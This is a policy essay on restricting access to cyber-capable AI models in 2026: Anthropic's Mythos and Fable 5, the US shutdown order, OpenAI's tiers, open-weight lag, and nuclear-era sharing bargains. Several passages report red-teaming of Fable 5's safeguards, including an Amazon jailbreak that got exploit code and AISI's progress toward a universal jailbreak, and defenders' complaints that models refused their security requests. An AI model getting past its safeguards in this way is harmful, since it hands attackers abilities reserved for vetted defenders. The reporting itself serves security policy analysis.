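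AISI tested the model with capture-the-flag exercises, in which it has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text, and cyber ranges, in which it has to carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement over earlier models on the exercises and significant improvement on the simulated attacks. AISI tested a newer version a month later. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, that version completed one range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

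The results on simulated networks are a stronger reason for restricting access than the discovery of single flaws. An attacker with a model that finds single flaws still needs the skill to combine them into an attack, but a model that completes the whole attack supplies much of that skill. However, three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. A simulated network is also an easier target than a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

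### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, and only Project Glasswing partners could use it. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers in place of Fable 5 when a request looks like hacking, most kinds of biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train a rival model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The company also required all traffic on both models to be kept for 30 days, by itself or its cloud partners, for safety purposes only. In the company's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks, but those tests did not include attempts to get round the safeguards. Other testers spent over 1,000 hours looking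 for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, and found none. AISI made some progress towards one in a short trial.

Anthropic had kept the model from the public in April, but from June it let the public use the model and relied on Fable 5's classifiers to block some uses. Far more people could now use it for ordinary programming and research, but anyone who got past the classifiers could get some of what Anthropic reserved for vetted users.

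### The American order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for the company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5.21 in the afternoon. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day.

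The government issued its order because of a jailbreak in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested could produce the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, and the government did not publish its order, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had other grounds.

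Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had approved a partial return of Mythos 5 after "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore the model to American companies and agencies, more than 100 of them according to Semafor, cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating over foreign access to Mythos 5 and gave no date for it. The company had added a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing and computing power for research.

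More than 100 senior American and allied security experts called for the order's repeal within a week, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile. A writer for Tech Policy Press described the leading models as a strategic resource closed to people with the wrong passport. Users of Fable 5 lost access in a single evening, far faster than India lost its fuel supply for Tarapur, where deliveries continued for some time after Congress changed the terms.

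### OpenAI's tiers and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave more people access than Anthropic did from the start. In April, while Anthropic was choosing its partners by hand, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security tasks, to users in its highest verification tier (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)). In August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and divided its programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Many defenders had complained about how often the leading models refused their requests (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)).

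Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed a larger model, Astra, because it reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Daybreak customers received it first, on 3 September, with a wider release to follow. By late November, the terms were as follows:

| Level of access | Who can get it | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised cyber models |
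|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Customers generally | Normal safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Normal safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue have to verify their identity and log in with a physical security key. OpenAI forbids customers to resell their access or build it into products for others, and lets them test only systems that they own or have permission to test. Customers can use GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses that they have registered. Buying a subscription does not guarantee approval.

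Anthropic has moved in the same direction. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, by late November security teams and life scientists could apply for its newest restricted model, which cost about a third as much as Mythos Preview. Both companies now offer the public a very capable model with safeguards and let applicants ask for fewer of them.

### Which governments got access

Anthropic briefed several American agencies before it announced Mythos Preview, and it gave the National Security Agency access. But it had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

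European governments had to wait for access to Anthropic's most advanced cyber model. Of eight national cybersecurity agencies that Politico asked in April, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model (The Decoder). The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that the European Commission spent weeks asking for access without success. OpenAI then offered its own cyber model to the Commission and to European governments and businesses.

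In early June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries access to Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) identified ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as the first EU body to receive access. The countries include Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times list reported by Business Today (2026). NATO and Samsung also received access.

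| Government or body | Known request or contact | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Briefings before the April announcement | Mythos Preview for the National Security Agency, and a say over who else gets access |
| Britain | AISI tested Mythos Preview and Fable 5's safeguards | Access for testing |
| European Union | The Commission asked for weeks in the spring | An offer from OpenAI, then Mythos for ENISA |
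| Japan | None reported | Mythos for the government and several financial institutions |
| China | A think tank linked to the government reportedly asked | A refusal |

The Japanese entry comes from Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. The Chinese entry is less certain because its source, Nihon Wire's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Think Tank's Request for Access* (2026), is a translation of another site's report.

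The White House had a say in whether Anthropic added partners. Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access* relays a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the White House opposed admitting more users. Officials had security concerns and also feared that too little computing power would be left for the US government. Nuclear guarantees have no limit like the one on computing power, because protecting another ally does not use up warheads.

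Users of a gated model also have to send their code through the developer's systems, because the model has to read a program to find its flaws. The Financial Times' *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* reports that when Anthropic made its offer, the two sides still had to settle how far the company could see into the bloc's systems. A government that worries about American spying might reasonably refuse such an offer even if it trusted the supply.

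### How long a restriction lasts

A restriction on a closed model works only until someone releases a similar model with open weights. Anyone can then download it, remove its safeguards and run it without a provider, and nobody can recall it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

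The estimate covers two models and relies on AISI's own tests, so it does not show how soon criminals could use either model effectively. AISI also counted from the closed models' release dates, but a company may finish a model well before releasing it. A gap measured against earlier models may not hold for Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance.

Other estimates cover general ability. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. It later found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated a shorter lag of about three months. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites Epoch AI's figure for certain capabilities, but also says that open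 models trail by more than six months. The figures differ partly because they cover different models and skills, but all of them are under a year.

If AISI's range applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would have been due between August and November 2026. It is unclear whether one had appeared by then. GLM-5.2 almost certainly did not qualify, since it came out in June and matched closed models older than Mythos. In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have models of this class within six to twelve months.

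A restriction also has to cover more models over time. Opus 5.5 belongs to the class below Mythos, but with its safeguards off it scored 67.6 per cent on one of Anthropic's cyber tests, compared with 61.7 per cent for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Anthropic now also vets users who want the full cyber abilities of Opus and Sonnet models.

The delay helps only if defenders use it. By early June, the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and verifying them, reporting them and installing the repairs had replaced finding them as the main difficulty. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, but it had admitted only about 200. Restricting access this tightly keeps out most attackers but also most defenders, and the excluded defenders have only a few months before a similar model may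 be free to download. The Decoder adds that the open models are much cheaper to run.

### Theft and imitation

A rival can also shorten the delay by imitating the model or by stealing its weights, which would give it the whole model at once. Weak account security is a smaller danger, because an intruder can use the model only until the developer notices. The technology site VKTR ran a headline saying that an unauthorised group had reportedly gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model days after its launch. Such access alone would not have given the group the weights.

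In distillation, a developer collects many of a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The resulting model is seldom as good as the original, but it costs much less than discovering the same abilities independently. Gated access makes distillation harder because fewer people can collect answers. Because Fable 5 was open to everyone, Anthropic gave it a classifier to detect requests that look like distillation.

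Nobody has established how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from imitation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. They did not prove it, and the model's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios. If the researchers are right, tighter access would lengthen the delay. If Chinese developers mostly made the progress themselves, restricting access would protect defenders for a few months without slowing the next open model.

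### Whether access or exclusion changed anyone's plans

Access would have a substitution effect if a firm or government that received a gated model stopped developing its own. Google is the best test among the firms, because it is a leading developer and had Mythos Preview from the first day. Google kept developing its own models, and in November Anthropic was comparing its newest model with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. This is not surprising, since Google could use Mythos Preview to check its own software but could not sell it. Most of the other partners, such as JPMorganChase, had no leading model to give up.

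Europe offers only weak evidence on whether access to another developer's model discourages governments from seeking their own. Anthropic told the Commission over the last weekend of May that ENISA would get access, and on 3 June the Commission presented a package of laws and investment meant to reduce European dependence. Access for one agency did not change the Commission's plans, but the package had long been in preparation and covered chips and data centres as well as models. It is unknown whether any state or firm quietly dropped a planned model because it had access to someone else's.

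The order of 12 June was a much stronger stimulus, and politicians reacted within days. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes British, French, Finnish and German politicians who wanted more European capacity or less dependence on the United States. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) urged France and Europe to build their own capacity for frontier AI research. It also objected that developers were using fears of catastrophe to justify closing off their best models, which limits competition.

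These were statements rather than programmes. The order cannot have caused the Commission's package, which came nine days earlier. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, worries about an American "kill switch" had already motivated the package. It aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years, and the Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from. Four days after the order, the French AI company Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion, but talks of that size usually start earlier.

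The German Marshall Fund mentions reports that the restrictions helped AI development in Asia, but does not name a programme that began because of the restrictions. China had already released DeepSeek V4 Pro by April. Part of Europe's response was to seek more reliable access, and the Commission's July plan on cybersecurity and AI includes a structured way of obtaining advanced models. OpenAI's offer in the spring also meant that the Commission could turn to another American supplier.

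It is therefore also unknown whether exclusion led any country to start or expand its own model programme. The order affected most users for less than three weeks, and only months have passed since then, far less time than a new programme would need to produce a leading model.

### The proposal for a joint model

Abecassis and colleagues warned about a cut-off seven months before it happened, in a blueprint published by an AI governance centre at Oxford University. They argue that countries without leading models face two bad choices. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, they become dependent on a supplier that can raise prices, copy sensitive data or withdraw the service. If they limit their use of such systems to stay independent, they may fall behind in economic and military power. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's computing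 power for AI, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent.

They compare four ways out, and favour the last:

| Strategy | Quality of the models | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | Several months behind | The supplier can refuse service | Low at first |
| Use open-weight models | More than six months behind | Some foreign dependence remains | Low |
| Support a national company | Behind the leaders | Partial, perhaps with foreign owners | High for each country |
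| Build a model jointly | Could match the leaders | Strong, under shared control | Shared |

The case for countries developing a model together depends mainly on the cost of training, which is the same whether one country uses the model or ten, while the cost of running it grows with use. The most expensive training run is projected to rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the computers needed for it from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Ten countries could split the 2028 costs for about $2.7 billion each. They would need to keep paying, because on these projections the cost of a leading run more than doubles every year.

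The blueprint notes that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them may have settled in America long ago and the figure doesn't show how many would move. The plan also depends on European data centres that are not yet finished. These would mostly use American-designed chips, which would leave Washington with another way to apply pressure. The blueprint acknowledges that the partnership could not remove every dependency at once.

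The partners would also have to decide who holds the weights. If a single centre kept them, its host country could cut off the others, as Washington did in June. If every member received a copy, no member could stop another from using it, and every member would become a new holder. The planners of NATO's joint fleet faced a similar conflict between control and independence, but they could give each ship a crew drawn from several countries.

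Opponents of national models think the drawbacks outweigh what a country would gain. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, argues that if many countries insist on complete domestic control, an arms race becomes more likely and military uses crowd out work on health or the climate. He proposes agreements under which countries share AI technology unless there is a specific security reason to withhold it. Countries that accept more transparency would get access to more advanced capabilities. The June order exposed a difficulty with this proposal, because a government can suddenly cite a security reason to withhold technology. Frazier recognises part of the problem, since he expects countries to find dependence increasingly hard to accept.

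Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that if European models are only a few percentage points worse, closing the gap may not justify an all-out race. She recommends smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries. A commentary published by VUB, a university in Brussels, also argues against responding to the order with a costly European model. The German Marshall Fund thinks Europe cannot achieve full independence and expects it to keep its own systems for national security while its businesses continue to use American ones.

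Open-weight models also weaken the case for a national programme. A country that has downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep running it even if China and the United States both object. For ordinary uses, a national programme would therefore have to justify its cost with a model perhaps six months ahead of a free one. The case for building is stronger for security work, where a few months can matter a great deal and a government may not trust a Chinese model. It would also be stronger if open releases stopped. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for this as the models become more dangerous.

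## Sharing with a rival: missile defence in the 1980s and AI now

Anthropic shared its restricted models mainly with organisations in friendly countries, and it reportedly refused a Chinese think tank that asked for access. In the 1980s, by contrast, Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defence with the Soviet Union, whose missiles it was supposed to stop. Several researchers now propose similar bargains for AI, in which a country would get chips, models or discoveries if it agreed to hold back.

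### Reagan's offer

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced a programme to research ways of destroying ballistic missiles in flight, partly from space. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Six days after the announcement, he told reporters that a future president could offer the finished defence to the Soviet Union, to prove that neither side needed its missiles any more. Walter Mondale, his opponent in the 1984 election, objected in a televised debate to giving the Soviet Union such advanced technology.

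Reagan went further shortly before he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in November 1985. He said in an interview that if the research succeeded, he would tell the whole world, "Here, it is available", and that the United States would not deploy the system until it had done away with its own nuclear missiles. This was a much larger concession than his earlier offer, because the United States was unlikely to give up its missiles alone, so Moscow could have blocked deployment by keeping its own. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that White House aides nevertheless explained it as a repeat of the earlier offer, which the Soviet government had already dismissed as unrealistic. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Sees Hope on Arms Control* reports that after the summit Reagan said his offer of the research should answer Soviet fears about weapons in space.

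The administration discussed similar terms in private. Defence Secretary Weinberger's June 1986 *Memorandum for the Record* describes making deployment depend on the verified elimination of all nuclear weapons. Once the United States knew the defence worked, it would make it available to the Soviet Union and the world as protection against missiles that a third country might build.

Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. On the first afternoon Reagan proposed a treaty that would commit the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as ballistic missiles were eliminated, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). The defences would guard both countries against cheating and anyone else's missiles. The Soviet Union would have gained a defence but given up its most important weapons.

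Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously. He pointed out that the United States would not let his country have oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records. He said that handing over the products of high technology would be "a second American Revolution" and would not happen. Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev replied that he did not think the president knew what the project contained.

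Reagan tried again the next morning. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he said the United States would share its research out of self-interest, because a technology available to everyone would threaten nobody. He compared the defences to the gas masks that people kept after governments had outlawed poison gas. Gorbachev instead wanted both countries to agree that, for ten years, neither would withdraw from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and SDI research would stay in the laboratory.

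The last American draft accepted the ten years but allowed all the research, development and testing that the treaty permitted, according to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986). The two governments disagreed about what the treaty permitted. Reagan rejected the laboratory limit, and the summit ended without an agreement.

### Why the promise was hard to believe

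Gorbachev's complaint about industrial equipment had a basis in American policy. The United States had restricted sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union since 1978, and it worked with its allies to keep many other technologies from the Soviet bloc. To share a missile shield, it would have had to hand over sensors, computers and weapons far more sensitive than anything it was then refusing to sell.

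The timing made the promise even less believable. The United States would have to keep it only after the research had succeeded, and by then the Soviet Union might already have dismantled many of its missiles. Reagan expected the next generation to enjoy the benefits, so keeping the promise would fall to later presidents, whom he could not bind. A treaty would have helped only partly, because the Senate would have had to approve it, Congress would have had to fund it, and a later president could have withdrawn from it, as George W. Bush did from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

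Sharing could also have weakened the defence. A Soviet engineer who knew how American sensors distinguished warheads from decoys could have designed better decoys. The United States would therefore have had a reason to withhold the most important details as long as either country had missiles. Reagan's argument from self-interest works best in a world without ballistic missiles, but Gorbachev had to decide what to do while they still existed.

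Gorbachev also said that he did not want the technology. He told Reagan that the Soviet Union would not build such a defence and that its response would be "asymmetrical", meaning different and presumably cheaper. He was partly bargaining, since Soviet engineers had worked on space weapons for years. In May 1987 they tried to launch a prototype of a laser station, which failed to reach orbit. Reagan's offer had evidently not ended the Soviet work.

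SDI never produced a shield, so the promise to share it was never tested. The closest thing to a test came in 1992, when the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, proposed a joint global defence and George H. W. Bush agreed to explore one. Bill Clinton's administration let the talks lapse, even though relations with Moscow were far better than in 1986.

### How a leader might buy off a laggard

A leader might give a rival something to keep it out of a race. Suppose that two countries are competing for a prize worth 100, and that racing costs the laggard 15. If the laggard has a 20 per cent chance of winning, it expects to win 20 on average, which leaves 5 after costs, so it will stay out only if the leader offers it at least 5. If its chance is 10 per cent, it expects to lose 5 by racing, so it would stay out without an offer.

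The leader in the first case would pay up to 20 to be sure of winning, so there is room for a deal. There would be room even in a close race, where a laggard with a 40 per cent chance would want at least 25 and the leader would pay up to 40. Stopping the race always saves the laggard's 15, which the two can divide. But the example assumes that both countries keep their word, so it leaves out the problem that defeated Reagan's offer.

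Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, adds this commitment problem. In its model, two rivals, one ahead of the other, decide in each period whether to do research. Research may bring a useful advance and eventually a breakthrough that gives the winner a lasting advantage. New technology can also go wrong in ways that harm both rivals. No court or government can make either side keep an agreement.

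In the bargain that Stafford and Trager study, the laggard stops its own research, and the leader shares some of its discoveries as it makes new ones. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research. The leader no longer has to fear that the laggard will reach the breakthrough first, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them tests new technology.

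A deal in which the leader pays the laggard money is more likely to collapse than one in which it shares knowledge. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, it moves further ahead while the laggard stands still, until the laggard is too far behind to be a threat and the leader can stop paying. Because the laggard can foresee this, it may refuse the deal at the start. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard also advances, and can still race if the leader stops sharing.

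The size of the gap matters most when the breakthrough is worth a great deal. Sharing can then prevent a race only if the gap is neither very small nor very large. If it is very small, the laggard has a good chance of winning and will not give up that chance for older discoveries. If it is very large, the leader has little to fear and may prefer to keep everything to itself. The laggard may then continue its research, because ordinary advances are useful even to a country that has no hope of winning. Where ordinary advances are worth less, a distant laggard gives up, as it did in the example.

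Some bargains can work even if neither side sees everything the other does, though poor monitoring rules out others. A laggard might do research in secret, but it would have to pay for the work and might have an accident that exposed it. If the breakthrough is probably far off, cheating may not be worthwhile. A leader might hide its discoveries, so the laggard could insist on deliveries at fixed intervals. This safeguard is less reliable, because a leader may have nothing to deliver through bad luck, and the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

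Reagan's offer was almost the reverse of this arrangement. In the model, the leader shares its lesser discoveries throughout and keeps the final breakthrough. Reagan proposed to share the breakthrough once the United States had developed it, and the Soviet Union would have had to trust him until then.

The model shows that such bargains are possible, but not that one would work between the United States and China. The best open Chinese AI models were four to eight months behind American ones in 2026, and nobody knows whether a bargain could work with that gap, because it depends on how much each government values winning. The model also treats a country as a single player, while private companies make most AI discoveries. And it assumes that the leader can share useful advances without giving away the breakthrough. The NPT's offer of civil nuclear technology relied on a similar separation,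 which is likely to be harder in AI because the same methods improve an AI system for many purposes at once.

A successful bargain would reduce the number of countries trying to build the technology, but not the number able to build it. The leader keeps its side of the deal because the laggard could otherwise resume the race, so the deal has to preserve the laggard's ability to do so.

### Safety devices for a rival's weapons

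The United States has helped rivals with nuclear technology, mostly to make their weapons and materials safer. The recipients already had nuclear weapons, so the help did not create any new nuclear-armed states. Coded locks like those on American bombs in Europe could reduce the number of people able to use a weapon.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared cases of such help to the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including some in which it failed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that he found both the complexity of the technology and the level of trust between the two sides to be important. A simple device is fairly easy to explain to a rival, but a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work together closely, and each side may learn something about the other's weapons that it was not supposed to know.

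An American official can explain the general idea of the coded locks on nuclear weapons without revealing how any particular bomb works, and Washington did share information about the locks with Moscow during the Cold War. But an engineer helping to fit one of the later locks would need to know the warhead's design, because those locks sit deep inside it.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes the cooperation with Moscow partly to earlier contact between experts. It says a lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, although circumstances otherwise favoured it. Another obstacle in Pakistan's case was American officials' fear that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them, which might have raised the overall risk. Press reports later said that Pakistani officials suspected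 American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their bombs. China's regulator raised a similar suspicion about Nvidia's chips in 2025. With so few cases, it is hard to say how much earlier contact mattered by itself.

Safety technology for AI is often harder to share than a simple lock, because it can also make a model more capable. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more common. A developer can use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests or follow the Chinese Communist Party's ideology. A test of hacking ability can also help train that ability. Research into how models work internally has occasionally suggested more efficient designs, which would particularly help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

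A safer AI system may also encourage its owner to take more risks with it. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase the danger by leading competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. American officials had the same worry about Pakistan.

RAND partly accepts the argument that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques anyway, but thinks that even a few months' lead could be valuable. It therefore considers topics such as risk management and accident reporting safer to discuss. The United States might also learn from these talks, since all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting. But because the talks would give away little, they would give China little reason to slow its own research.

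### Proposals that offer access in return for restraint

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency that would check how well each country regulates its largest training runs. The reward for meeting the agency's standards would be access to the most advanced chips, which only compliant countries could import under a Secure Chips Agreement. A registry would identify each chip, and inspectors would audit owners at random to check that they had not passed chips on. The agency would also promote research and wider access to AI.

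Belfield thinks this could be easier to enforce than controls on nuclear equipment. The sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list each have 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chip production depend on one to three companies. The largest data centres are also hard to hide. He acknowledges that the plan would be much less useful if better methods let developers train leading models with far fewer chips, or spread the training over many small sites.

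A country that broke the agreement would lose future chips but keep those it already had. Losing future chips would be a serious penalty for the Gulf states, which have no other source of leading chips. It would be a weaker penalty for China, the country the United States most wants to restrain. China blocked imports of most of the H200 chips that the United States was willing to sell it in 2026, so it would be unlikely to accept foreign inspection to import more.

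Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the leader should stop too. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI much more capable than humans would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. Their treaty would begin with the United States and China and eventually try to include every country. It sets limits on the number of arithmetical operations that a developer may use to train a model:

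- **Above 10²⁴ operations**, the treaty would ban training. DeepSeek's R1 model used about four times as many.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴**, a developer would need approval and would have to accept monitoring.
- **Below 10²²**, a developer could train freely.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s working at half their top speed would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore avoid the approval process fairly easily, but could not quickly train a banned model.

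At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the monitored chips. The United States and China would also use their own intelligence services to check on each other and everyone else, because neither would rely on an international body alone. The treaty would restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or undermine the checks. Countries that joined could keep using existing AI and might get access to computing facilities for permitted work. Those that refused or cheated could face sanctions, visa bans and the loss of their chip supply, and the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project if necessary.

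This treaty depends much more on pressure than on supply. Because the leader would stop as well, it would have few new discoveries to share. The gap between the two countries should stay roughly constant, so each could still threaten to resume the race, as in Stafford and Trager's model. But Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would be giving up its lead, and say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

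Another GovAI report, published in 2025 by Claire Dennis and colleagues, looks at ways of sharing the benefits of AI more widely. A country could share the means of developing AI, such as computing power, or access to finished models, or the money those models earn. It could do any of these without asking for a promise of restraint in return. If it did want such a promise, access to models would be the easiest to use as leverage, because it is the easiest to withdraw.

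| Proposal | What is on offer | Who verifies | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's chip agreement | Advanced chips, and wider access to AI through the agency | An international agency | No further chip imports |
| MIRI's treaty | Continued use of existing AI, and possibly computing facilities | Inspectors, plus American and Chinese intelligence | Sanctions, a chip cut-off and possibly disruption of the project |
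| GovAI's sharing options | Computing power, access to models or money | Nobody, unless the supplier sets conditions | The supplier can stop providing more |

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz also reviews, combines several of these elements. Participating countries would regulate their own leading developers, share the benefits of AI broadly and jointly withhold essential inputs from countries that stayed out. He named it after Atoms for Peace, although Eisenhower's programme mostly did not withhold inputs from non-participants.

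### Criticism of the nuclear comparison

All these proposals borrow something from nuclear policy, and Hatz lists several reasons critics give for distrusting the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect. Private companies do most AI development, experts disagree about the dangers, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

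These objections affect some proposals more than others. Software is hard to detect, which is a strong argument against controlling finished models but a weaker one against controlling chips, which are physical objects made in a few factories. Rapid change is a greater problem for Belfield's and MIRI's proposals, because a limit on computing power gradually loses its effect as developers learn to get better models from the same number of operations. Somebody would have to keep lowering the limit.

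Restraint is harder with AI because it has so many uses. A country can give up nuclear weapons and still have electricity, medicine and a modern economy, but it may fear falling behind in all of these if it gives up training leading AI models. A supplier also has more to offer as a result, but the recipient would probably want very firm guarantees before depending on foreign models for so much. After the American order of 12 June, few governments would regard access as guaranteed.

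Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whom Hatz discusses at length, make the political objection that rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American offer of international control, because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Reagan cited the same offer at Reykjavik as proof of good faith.

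This is a serious problem for Belfield's agreement, since the United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips. It applies less to MIRI's treaty, which would stop American companies as well. But China might still object to freezing the race while it was behind, and other countries would object to two powers setting the rules for everyone.

Boudreaux and colleagues add that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping the bomb from others. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would look like. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have suggested that the threat of sabotage could make countries vulnerable in this way, because each could attack the other's data centres if the other came close to superintelligence. That threat might discourage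 a race, but it could also lead governments to hide their data centres, which would make compliance with every proposal here harder to verify.

Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, answers that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself, and the Baruch Plan at least shows that governments once seriously considered handing a powerful technology to an international authority. This is a reasonable case for studying nuclear history, but it doesn't make any particular proposal more likely to work.

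### The American and Chinese talks

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to far less than any of these plans involved. In September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. Washington also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and the next exchange was due by November. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has since said that Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about the use of nuclear weapons in November 2024.

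An incident channel is the kind of non-technical cooperation RAND recommended. It could help prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and may give officials and experts the contacts they would need for a larger agreement. But it offers neither side technology in return for restraint. The United States moved in the opposite direction that November, when it restricted rentals of advanced chips to Chinese companies.
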